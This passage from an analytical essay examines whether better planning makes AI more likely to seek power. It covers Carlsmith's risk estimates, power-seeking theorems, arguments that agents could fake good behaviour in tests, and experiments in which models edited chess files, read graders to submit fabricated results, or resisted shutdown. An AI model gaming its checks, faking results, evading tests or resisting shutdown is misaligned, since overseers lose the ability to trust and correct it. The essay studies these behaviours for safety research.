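| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
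| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Agentic planning means using a world model to pursue an objective, an ability Carlsmith credits AlphaGo with. Strategic awareness, which AlphaGo lacks, means that the world model also covers, fairly accurately, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. A language model that writes a business plan on request counts as an agentic planner only if it chooses its output to advance some objective.

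Agentic planning is part of the definition in the top row, and its usefulness is Carlsmith's main reason for the 80% in the second row. Much valuable work involves achieving a chosen result in unfamiliar conditions, with little room for trial and error. He admits that people have a poor record of guessing which abilities a task requires, and says he would take substantial comfort if AI could do this work without planning. Dividing the work among several programs might not avoid the problem, though. Suppose one program proposes strategies for a company, another predicts how much each would earn, another checks whether they are legal and another hands out the sub-tasks. Together they form a system that tries to increase the company's earnings, even though none of the four does so on its own.

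Progress in planning bears most directly on the top two rows. If both were certain and the other figures stayed the same, the total would rise only from about 5% to about 10%. It would still be uncertain whether developers can prevent unintended power-seeking and whether society can contain it. In 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to above 10% but gave no new figures for the separate premises. He also warned that his original total had ranged from about 1% to 40% when he used plausible low and high inputs.

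Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked, collected a dozen reviews of his report. Eleven reviewers gave a probability for strong incentives, and ten put it between 50% and 90%. They disagreed far more about how hard it would be to avoid power-seeking, with estimates from 0.1% to 80%. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The lowest came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who has also criticised the mathematical case for instrumental convergence in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The highest came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism about AI. Soares calls Carlsmith's estimate of 5% much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

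### Two senses of planning

Another reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, put the total at 0.4% and thought he and Carlsmith had not understood each other about planning. He asked Carlsmith to compare the Go program AlphaGo with and without its tree search. With search, the program can use extra time to simulate more games and pick a better move, but extra time doesn't improve the network's choice without it. Only the version with search counts as planning in the strict sense Garfinkel preferred. He accepted that in a looser sense a network might do something like a search in a single pass from input to output, but he thought the network would need a huge number of layers, the successive stages of calculation inside it.

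Carlsmith meant planning in the looser sense, in which a system plans if something like a simulation happens inside it and helps determine what it does. He interpreted Garfinkel's sense as requiring that the simulations also improve the system's later behaviour, so that it would do better if it faced the same problem again. He agreed that this kind of planning is more dangerous, because the system can change its behaviour without any new data and surprise its developers.

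But he thought the looser kind was enough for instrumental convergence, and his example resembles an incremental gain. Suppose a series of planners shows no sign of seeking power. Developers then train another that can run more sophisticated simulations, which show that power would help in some situations. The new system may have the same goal as the old ones, yet power-seeking appears for the first time. This is the clearest way for a small planning gain to matter, but it works only if the earlier planners already had an objective that power would serve.

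Garfinkel suspected that people underestimate how much these differences over the meaning of "planning" contribute to disagreements about AI risk, especially about whether training gives systems goals their designers did not choose. Someone who uses the strict sense may see no planner in a very capable network, while someone who uses the loose sense expects planning, and with it instrumental convergence, to appear inside the network as it improves.

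Reasoning models have since made the strict sense easier to satisfy. A network with a fixed number of layers can carry out a long series of steps by writing out a chain of thought, and extra test-time compute often improves its answer. An agent that keeps notes can also do better when it returns to a problem, which comes close to Carlsmith's reading of Garfinkel. Neither fact shows what objective, if any, the planning serves.

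### Soares's argument from success

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares uses "want" to describe behaviour alone, to try to avoid the question of what happens inside a system, including whether it has feelings. In his sense, an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals.

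Soares argues that doing long tasks and wanting things are "two sides of the same coin". The world is too large and surprising for anyone to plan a long task completely in advance. A chess program cannot print all its moves before the game, because the right move depends on its opponent's replies. A biologist cannot write down beforehand what to conclude from every possible result of every experiment. To succeed, a system must deal with each surprise as it comes and then return to the same target, since one that switched targets after every setback would rarely reach any of them.

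Soares adds that the target need not be the one the developers had in mind. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Pursuing these used to lead to descendants, so an observer might have thought humans were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Once humans invented contraception, they could satisfy those wants without having children. Soares expects training to produce a similar mix of goals that merely accompanied success during training. He expects that by the time anyone notices, the system will be very good at getting past obstacles and will treat a person who tries to shut it down as another obstacle.

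Hard tasks plausibly favour this sort of steering, but it depends on the task. *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"* points out that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, without any search. In more complex settings, reasoning towards an outcome generally works better than such rules, unless it takes too much computation, and in practice a mixture works best. How much goal-directedness helps therefore depends on how many surprises a task contains as well as on how long it takes. METR's tasks are cleaner than real work, so a rise in the time horizon measured on them probably requires less persistence than the same rise would in a business or a laboratory.

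### Can a system plan without wanting anything?

In a long exchange in the comments on Soares's post, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said he thought Soares had greatly overstated the link. Suppose a system is good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" Christiano proposed asking it about Y instead. If its advice about Y is equally good, it is skilled at finding means but has no attachment to X, and its user can change what it pursues by changing the prompt. He noted that language models could already suggest ways around obstacles when asked, so they already had wants by Soares's definition. Arguments for catastrophe need wants that people cannot control or test for, and Christiano accused Soares of switching from the first meaning to the second.

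Christiano expected more capable systems to be more likely to want things. He thought they would most likely want reward itself, or something that had reliably accompanied reward during training. But he attributed this tendency to general competence and saw no special connection with long tasks.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who has written widely on AI forecasting, defended Soares. He granted that a system that wanted only what its prompt told it to want would be very safe, but said that it would still want something. He treated whether people can see and control its wants as a separate question to settle afterwards. His defence supports the claim in the title of Soares's post, but concedes much of what makes the argument frightening. A system is dangerous when it has the wrong goal and resists correction, and success at long tasks doesn't establish either of these.

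Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents of 2023 did not worry him in this respect because engineers had designed the prompts and software that kept them on course, and anyone could read an agent's intermediate goals in its chain of thought. He warned that these reasons would no longer hold if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning and most of the agents' ability came from it. Developers have since moved a long way in that direction, beginning with o1. This removes one of the better reasons for assuming that agents haven't formed unintended goals, though it doesn't prove that they have.

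In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen says he used to think that language models could be useful without choosing actions for the sake of an outcome, and that they couldn't have the wrong goals if they had none. He still considers this about right for the models in use when he wrote. But he says he was wrong to assume it would stay true of models capable of research, which he now thinks must be goal-directed to some degree. He also disagrees that the danger depends on how much reinforcement learning is used. If he is right, developers could not make a capable research system safe simply by using less of it.

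One commenter challenged Soares to make predictions and offered some. The commenter gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers liked at least as often as a random novel from an American bookshop, and, if that happened, an 85% chance that models "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it, without general goals that carried over from one situation to another. But the commenter did not know how to define "tool-like" in terms Soares would accept. Another participant replied that defining it was almost the whole disagreement. The date has passed, and without such a definition even an excellent AI novel would not resolve that disagreement.

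Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI alignment, later reviewed the post and agreed with its main observation. When investors complain that AI cannot run a company on its own and safety researchers are relieved that it doesn't pursue long-term goals, they are talking about the same fact. But he saw nothing in the post that proves catastrophe, and listed three ways out:

- An AI could pursue a long-term goal and also want to act with integrity or be helpful, with the second desire winning when the two conflict. Many people are like this.
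- Developers could build the AI's wants so that they don't lead it to turn against people in new situations. For example, a person might rate each hour of a six-month project by how sensible the actions looked, without rewarding the final result. The AI might then learn to take actions that the rater would approve of, and not to secure the result by any means.
- People could decline to build AI that carries out long tasks on its own, and keep humans involved at each stage.

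Companies now compete to sell agents that work for hours without supervision, so the last of these is becoming less realistic. Rating actions hour by hour may be compatible with long tasks, but Byrnes himself doubts whether it is practical, and raters can miss harm in work they don't understand. Safety therefore depends heavily on good motives that hold up under pressure. Soares argues that training will probably miss the intended target, but he gives no reason to think such motives are impossible. His claim is about training methods, so it needs evidence from trained systems.

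### Are effective plans dangerous in themselves?

Most of these replies assume that a system that supplies plans but wants nothing would be fairly safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, rejected that assumption in a late 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. As Shah (2022) summarises his reasoning, people will keep improving AI until it either destroys the world or helps someone take a step drastic enough to stop others from destroying it. Yudkowsky's argument is that the AI must produce plans with enormous effects in both cases, and that the simplest way to get such plans is to select them for their consequences.

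Ngo agreed that a lot of this kind of selection would be dangerous, but he thought other features of AI would matter more in the years before then. He expected AI to become far better than people at understanding the world, and at narrower work such as alignment research, before it became far better at seeking power. He argued that such work depends less on pursuing large ambitions over long periods. He also thought a system might plan effectively for goals that concern the plan itself, such as deferring to a human user.

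In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), Shah describes Yudkowsky as finding narrow AI alignment researchers plausible but unlikely. Yudkowsky replies that the idea is not plausible, and that AI which does better alignment research than people is dangerous because the work itself is so powerful.

If Yudkowsky is right, it doesn't help much that a model has no wants and only writes plans for people to carry out. The search that produced a plan kept whatever scored well, and the score may not have reflected everything people care about. This worry is serious when a plan is too complicated for anyone to check, such as a redesign of a country's electricity supply, but much weaker when people can check the result independently. For example, a computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line, however powerful the search that found it. Yudkowsky's claim therefore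 seems too broad if it covers all effective plans, and is strongest for plans with large, irreversible effects that people can't check.

### From one task to every situation

Soares makes a good case that succeeding at a long task with surprises requires persistently pursuing some target while the task lasts. Carlsmith makes a good case that a planner with a broad world model and the wrong objective would often have reason to seek power. Neither argument shows that training produces a system that carries an unintended objective from one task to the next. A company wants its agent to persist at a task but drop it when told to do something else, and it can train for both.

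*Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue, addresses this gap. One participant claims that high capability implies long-term goals that stay the same across situations, because a system would abandon context-dependent goals if it reflected on them. The other agrees that some tasks require some goal-directedness, but finds the rest of the argument weak. The claim about reflection may hold for a system that examines and revises its own goals, but a system can complete a week's worth of programming without doing so.

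Soares's remark about people as obstacles has a similar weakness. An agent that works around a failed test need not have learned to work around a person at the off switch, because developers can reward the first and penalise the second. Carlsmith considers a version of instrumental convergence that, like Soares's argument, is based on how a system behaves and not on whether it plans. People might expect a system that has reliably produced some outcome in many circumstances to seek power in a new one where power would help. He finds this prediction weaker if training has selected against observable power-seeking. How well that training holds up in unfamiliar situations is an empirical question.

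In October 2023 there was little evidence on whether carrying out long tasks requires having goals. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified objectives, but no public example of one seeking power against its designers' wishes. One of the six researchers Hadshar interviewed thought that systems were not yet goal-directed enough to do so. The question can now be tested more directly, using agents that work for hours or days and the 2026 incidents in which some of them overstepped their instructions.

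A system with a lasting, unintended goal would still need a reason to act on it. Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* separates a system's capacity to plan and the content of its goals from its incentives, which include a realistic chance that a bid for power would succeed. Better planning directly increases that capacity and can also raise the chance of success. A system that had cooperated because it expected a bid for power to fail might therefore stop cooperating once it became more capable, even if its goals had not changed.

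## Do the power-seeking theorems apply to better planners?

Some critics say that the idea of instrumental convergence projects human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proved that in many environments most goals make it optimal to keep options open. Researchers, including Turner, have since disagreed about what the proofs imply for real systems.

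### States, rewards and power

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. The environment has a finite number of states, such as the possible screens of a video game. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state and represents the agent's goal.

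The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so a reward three steps away counts for an eighth of its value when γ = 0.5 and 97% when γ = 0.99. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy produces the largest possible total of discounted rewards.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, they work out the best total an agent could earn from there under each of many reward functions, and take the average:

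Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the highest total reward achievable starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and can't control that reward. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

### A worked example

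Suppose an agent must enter state A or state B. If it enters A, it stays there for good. If it enters B, it moves at the next step to C or D, whichever it prefers, and stays there. Each of the four states has a reward drawn independently between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

An agent in A can only collect A's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent in B can move to whichever of C and D has the higher reward, which averages 2/3. The power of A is therefore 1/2 and the power of B is 2/3, whatever the discount factor.

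How often the agent prefers B does depend on the discount factor. Write a and b for the rewards of A and B, and m for the higher of the rewards of C and D. On a scale from 0 to 1, entering A is worth a and entering B is worth (1 − γ)b + γm. Because a is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale, the chance that it falls below B's value is simply the average of B's value:

chance of preferring B = (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

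An agent that cares only about the next step (γ = 0) prefers B half the time. This rises to 58% at γ = 0.5 and approaches two thirds as γ approaches 1, where only the final states matter. A, C and D are equally likely to be the best final state, and B leads to C and D. If B led to n final states, the agent would prefer B n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 90% for nine states and 99% for 99. If A represents being switched off and B leads to many final states, the agent prefers to stay on for nearly all of these random goals.

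### What the theorems require

The general results do not need uniform random rewards. Any three different numbers, say 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to A, C and D in six ways. In four of them, the 10 goes to C or D, which are reached through B. In the theorems, "most" means that among all the ways of rearranging a reward function's values over the states, at least as many favour the first action as favour the second.

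One theorem holds for every discount factor, but only under strict conditions. The futures available after the first action must contain a copy of those available after the second, once the labels of some states are swapped. The agent must also have no other way to reach either set of states. The example doesn't meet these conditions, because an agent that picks A settles at once, while one that picks B must pass through B first.

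Another theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run, so what matters is where they can settle. If one set of final states (or repeating cycles) contains a copy of another, and the sets don't overlap, most rearrangements favour ending up in the larger set. The example does meet this condition. So do many models of shutdown, which represent it as a single state with no exit. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible.

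Even in these models, seeking power is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for most of them it is a detour.

### Patience, foresight and accuracy

The example makes it easy to confuse a more patient agent with one that plans better. Raising γ makthe agent care more about later rewards, but does not make it better at getting them. An agent's planning can improve without any change in γ.

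Looking further ahead is a gain in planning, and it can have the same effect as patience. Suppose an agent has γ close to 1 but can see only one step ahead. It compares the rewards of A and B and picks B half the time, just like an agent with no interest in the future. If it can see two steps ahead, it discovers C and D and picks B two thirds of the time. Seeing a hundred steps ahead doesn't change this, because there is nothing more to find. Extra foresight makes no difference to an agent with γ = 0.

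Greater accuracy can make an agent more successful without making it more likely to keep its options open. Suppose a patient agent knows about all the final states but judges their rewards so badly that its estimates are random numbers. It still chooses B two thirds of the time, because the highest of its three estimates belongs to C or D that often. It picks the side with the best final state only 56% of the time, and its average reward is 1/2. A perfectly accurate agent also chooses B two thirds of the time, but it always picks the side with the best final state and averages a reward of 3/4.

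Better planning changes the agent's tendency when it lets the agent find new options. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues compare a region with two easily reached final states to one with three, two of which are almost impossible to find because each requires one exact action out of astronomically many. An agent that cannot find those two has more real power in the first region, while a perfect planner has more in the second. Learning the environment also makes the agent more powerful overall. With uniform rewards, its power at the start rises from 1/2 when it acts at random to 3/4 when it can reach three of the five final states, and to 5/6 when it can reach all five.

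This is a mathematical version of Carlsmith's example, in which a planner with better simulations seeks power although its predecessors did not. Mathematically, the newly found options need not depend on resisting shutdown, but in practice many of them would, since a system that is off has few options left to discover.

### Agents that are not optimal

No real system follows an optimal policy in a complicated environment, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the power-seeking result does not depend on optimality. A procedure that makes a choice based on a setting, such as a reward function, is retargetable if changing the setting can redirect it from one group of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to the first group can be turned into n distinct settings that lead to the second, then at least n times as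 many settings lead to the second group as to the first. Choosing a final outcome at random meets this condition, but always choosing the same outcome does not.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms and collects items such as keys and swords. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores this game so poorly that it never leaves the first room, whatever rewards the items carry. A better algorithm that can explore the next three rooms will fetch a sword if the sword is worth more than the key in the first room. Go-Explore, an algorithm from 2021, explores even more widely, so changing the rewards can redirect it to more places.

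Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training and planning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because a useful algorithm has to work for many tasks. This is the closest the theorems come to a claim about incremental gains. On this view, weak agents fail to resist shutdown because they cannot learn the long sequences of actions required, and that protection disappears as they improve.

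But retargetability also lets developers point a system at safe outcomes. Christiano's hypothetical adviser is highly retargetable because a user could switch it from X to Y by changing the prompt. The theorem counts the settings that lead to power-seeking, so it doesn't show which setting developers will choose. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results would not be worrying if the AI's goals matched human interests.

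### From open options to disempowerment

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even a correct theorem of this kind falls far short of a case for catastrophe. He separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money, for example, would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, and the theorems mostly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but do not prove it.

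Thorstad also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the logic of the theorems, most reward functions would then favour going in. In the worked example, putting 98 final states behind A would cut the share of goals that favour B from two thirds to 2%. A clever agent would presumably see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and ignore their number. But if what the states mean matters more than how many there are, shutdown being only one state is little evidence that an agent would avoid it.

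A defender of the theorems could reasonably answer that most useful goals concern the world outside the machine, where being switched off closes far more options than it opens. But this answer relies on an assumption about what the agent wants, and the theorems were interesting largely because they seemed to need so few such assumptions.

Rearranging rewards is also a strange way to predict what a particular agent will do. Thorstad imagines valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous. Thorstad argues in his earlier paper that the theorems describe what might happen if developers used no judgement in designing the system.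 Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that avoids harmful power-seeking.

The relevance of the theorems therefore depends largely on how training goes wrong. If training produces a slightly distorted version of the intended goals that still includes a strong concern for people, it hardly matters how many other goals would favour taking power. That number becomes relevant again if, as Soares expects, training produces a mixture of goals without such concern. The theorems don't model training, so they don't show which outcome is more likely.

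Thorstad expects capable systems to understand morality well enough to avoid the worst mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a language model can recognise a terrible plan, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do if such a plan were available to it.

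### Which kinds of power does a planner need?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds three biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards preserving its own desires, and towards choices that give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly, if at all. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

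Gallow's third bias agrees with Turner's theorems, but it doesn't imply that an agent would want to disempower people. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that removing humans could reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. But a result about random desires can fail to capture convergence that comes from how the world is laid out. Two complete plans might be equally likely to suit a random goal, even though nearly all the best plans start with the same step. Whether acquiring resources is such a step depends on the environment and on what the agent can already do.

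Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, trace much of the confusion to the word "power", which they give three meanings:

- Resource control is command over things that matter to humanity, such as money, energy and other people's actions.
- Goal-robust power is being well placed to achieve one particular goal despite surprises.
- Goal-agnostic power is being well placed to achieve many different goals, which is close to what Turner and colleagues measure.

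They expect capable planners to seek the second kind, and treat this as a feature of planning itself. A traveller's plan to take the bus to the airport is more robust if she also has money for a taxi. But control of resources is the most dangerous kind, and a robust plan may not need much of it. A mathematician needs enough money for food and shelter, but she might not give up years of research to become rich.

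Better planning could therefore lead an AI to seek fewer resources in some cases. Levinstein and Rushing say that a robust planner must be able to judge how fragile its plans are, work backwards from its goal, and break the goal into the conditions that have to hold along the way. An agent that does this well would seek only the resources its plan requires. They imagine an AI devoted to calculating π that, instead of seizing chip factories, tries to keep the economy that supplies them healthy. It might also seed the galaxy with hardy microbes engineered to do the calculation, though that plan is also somewhat worrying. They remain agnostic about whether advanced AI would seek dangerous control of resources, and give a probability of about 25% that it would do so in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

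### Turner's later doubts

In March 2024, Turner wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because he mistakenly believed that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek reward. In his view, reward mainly controls how strongly training adjusts the network after each action. A high reward makes the network more likely to repeat the action, but it doesn't follow that the network seeks reward.

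He also rejected arguments that predict what training will produce by counting the possible results, using an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of two four-digit numbers. Almost every function that fits those 992 sums gets nearly all the others wrong, yet the trained network could do sums it had not seen. A count of possible systems is therefore very weak evidence of which one training will find. Turner listed his two theorem papers as examples of irrelevant counting arguments.

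But he was mainly arguing against the idea that ordinary language models would start scheming against people as they grew, without any training to pursue goals. He explicitly left out systems that developers train to be autonomous agents, and he still worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. Six months later OpenAI announced o1, and companies now do both. His memo is a good reason to give the theorems less weight, but it is much less informative about the safety of the agents developers have built since.

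### Long-term planning agents and the problem of testing them

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell made a different argument, one that did not involve counting goals, in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024. They considered what they call long-term planning agents, which prefer plans they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period. The category includes reinforcement learning systems that pursue long-run reward, but not systems that only imitate people.

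Their main concern is that a very capable agent of this kind would try to secure its reward by taking control of whatever supplies it. Cohen had set out the reasoning in a 2022 paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. In the paper's example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. The agent can't tell from its experience so far whether its reward depends on the number on the box or on whatever the camera sees. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a high number in front of the camera. If this works, the agent's best long-term plan is to keep the paper there and stop anyone from removing it. More resources would always make that a little more certain, and people who wanted to use the same resources, or to switch the agent off, would be in its way.

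Cohen and his co-authors argue that safety tests of such an agent would be either dangerous or uninformative. To find out whether it would escape human control, testers would have to give it a real chance to escape, which is dangerous, or a fake one. An agent that recognised the fake would have good reason to behave well until it got a real chance. Cohen and his co-authors therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Regulators would estimate the computing power and other resources needed to build a dangerous one, and control those resources. Developers would have to report on the systems they build and the resources they use.

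The argument assumes that the trained agent plans for reward, or for some other long-term goal that conflicts with human control. Turner disputes that trained agents plan for reward. The argument also assumes that the agent can tell a test from a real opportunity, and that testers can judge it only by its behaviour. If they could read its goals from its internal workings, they wouldn't have to rely on fake opportunities to get evidence safely. Misbehaviour in a fake test reveals a problem, but good behaviour doesn't show that the agent is safe, because it may have recognised the test. Developers can learn something from weaker models that don't recognise tests, but a good result might not carry over to a successor that does.

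"Long-term" in this argument describes how far into the future the agent's goal extends, which is closer to the discount factor than to METR's time horizon. An agent can spend a week on a programming task and have no goals for anything after it ends. Training that rewards only the finished program gives the agent no direct reason to secure anything for the following year, although it might still learn a goal that outlasts the task. A rule based only on task length would therefore catch some agents with no long-term goals, and could miss an agent that does short tasks to further a goal years away.

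## Do stronger reasoners misbehave more in experiments?

Experiments can test the effect of training, which the power-seeking theorems leave out. Researchers have trained models to reason better, let them reason for longer and changed the time horizon used in training, then measured how often they misbehave. Most of the misbehaviour is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure of success in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a coding agent might edit the tests so that its faulty program passes. Reward hacking is far short of seizing power, but measuring it shows whether models that are better at finding ways to reach a goal also use ways that nobody wanted.

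### Cheating at chess

In early 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave language models command-line access to a computer and told them to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. The models could enter moves or tamper with the game's files. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 45 of 122 games, for instance by overwriting the file that recorded the position. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 also cheated without encouragement, though less often. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had not been trained to reason at length, cheated only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

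The older models cheated once they were given a hint, so they evidently had some idea of how to do it, and ability alone doesn't explain the difference. But the models differed in many other ways, including who trained them and on what. The test had only one task, which no model could complete honestly, and the models were told to win but not to play fair. The test showed that some reasoning models would cheat without a hint, but not that reasoning was the cause.

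### Models before and after reasoning training

Comparing a model with its own earlier version removes many of these differences. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) did this for four pairs of publicly available models, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1. It introduced eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its user would not want. In one, the model had to summarise some articles, but one of the files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was tested separately from the pairs, noticed the empty file, read the grading program, saw that the program checked only the format, and invented a summary. In another setting, a model sorting a user's email could hide a message that recommended a rival assistant.

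Reasoning training raised the rate of such behaviour in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. The average rise was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. The training included many coding problems, so the models may have learned to cheat on those, or they may have learned a general style of reasoning that makes cheating more likely. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell which because they had no access to the training runs. Some of the earlier versions could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat, so part of the increase came from greater ability.

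*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found an even larger gap when it gave 13 models realistic computer tasks with shortcuts available. DeepSeek-V3 cheated on 0.6% of tasks, and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, cheated on 13.9%. Each model attempted about 180 tasks, so that is roughly 1 case for DeepSeek-V3 and 25 for R1-Zero. In one case, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a prediction model. It read the script that would check its submission, saw that the script never opened the trained model, and handed in an empty model file with made-up results.

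However, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without the examples of good answers that V3 learned from, so it may have cheated more partly because nobody had taught it how to behave. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which can also reason at length, did not cheat at all. Later training can evidently suppress the behaviour, although Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Simple precautions, such as removing an answer file that the agent was not meant to see, cut cheating by 88% without lowering the success rate.

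The best evidence about the cause comes from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), in which researchers trained models themselves on logic puzzles whose answer is a general rule. When the training checked only whether an answer gave the right results on the cases in the puzzle, the models learned shortcuts that passed the check without finding the rule. When it also checked the answer on a disguised version of the puzzle, the incentive for shortcuts disappeared. Reinforcement learning for reasoning therefore doesn't have to produce cheating, but it readily does when cheating can earn the reward. Rewards that can't be earned by cheating are much harder to design for a week of office work than for logic puzzles.

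### More cheating, but less talk of power

Reward hacking is different from seeking power, and results from one model family suggest that one can increase while the other decreases. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues at the National University of Singapore published InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios designed to elicit the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts, such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted actions. A second language model judges whether each response contains such behaviour. Their paper, *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, reported that models trained mainly by direct reinforcement learning gave such responses about twice as often as models trained on human ratings. Here again, the models differed in many other ways.

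Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the same scenarios to test OLMo-3-7B-Think at several points in its training. They chose this model because its developers had released versions from many stages. Before reinforcement learning, the share of scenarios in which the model gave instrumental responses rose from 25% to 38% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. It reached 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% in the finished model. Comparing only two stages could therefore have shown either a large rise or a large fall, depending on which stages were chosen. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 36% at the first stage to 22% at the last.

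Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had tested the same two versions of that larger model and found that the later one cheated 32% more often. The same training appears to have made the model more likely to cheat on tasks but less likely to propose evading shutdown or deceiving people. Alparslan and colleagues plausibly suggest that such proposals became less likely because rewards for correct answers in mathematics and programming give little direct incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. A model can still earn those rewards by fooling the program that checks its answers.

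The fall is uncertain, partly because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the smaller model's responses at the peak, compared with 69% overall. Alparslan and colleagues also limited each response to 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Reasoning training often makes models write out longer reasoning, as it did with R1-Zero, so the later versions may have reached this limit before proposing anything. Even a reliable fall would show only that the model wrote such plans less often, not that it would act differently as an agent.

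### Thinking for longer

A developer can also change how long a model reasons without retraining it. If better planning itself caused misbehaviour, the same model should behave worse when it reasons for longer.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result of this kind. Models answered multiple-choice questions about being switched off, such as how they felt about being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. OpenAI's o3 moved slightly the other way, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1 stayed at about 71%. Claude tended to discuss shutdown in practical terms when it reasoned briefly, but wrote more about its reluctance when it reasoned at length, often adding that the reluctance might be simulated.

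This was the clearest trend among 15 safety tests, and Gema and colleagues focused on it for that reason. Most of the other results were flat or noisy, and with so many combinations of test and model, a few would show a trend by chance. The questions also asked what the model felt, and its answers had no consequences. Longer reasoning can also make answers less accurate. In the same paper, Claude Opus 4 answered simple counting questions almost perfectly without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it thought for longer about questions padded with irrelevant mathematics.

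Reasoning effort has a small effect on measured cheating, and the effect varies between models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models at low and high reasoning effort. All six cheated more at high effort, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced cheating. Two Claude models cheated at least as much without extended reasoning as at high effort. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* found that GPT-5-mini's use of shortcuts rose steadily from low effort to high.

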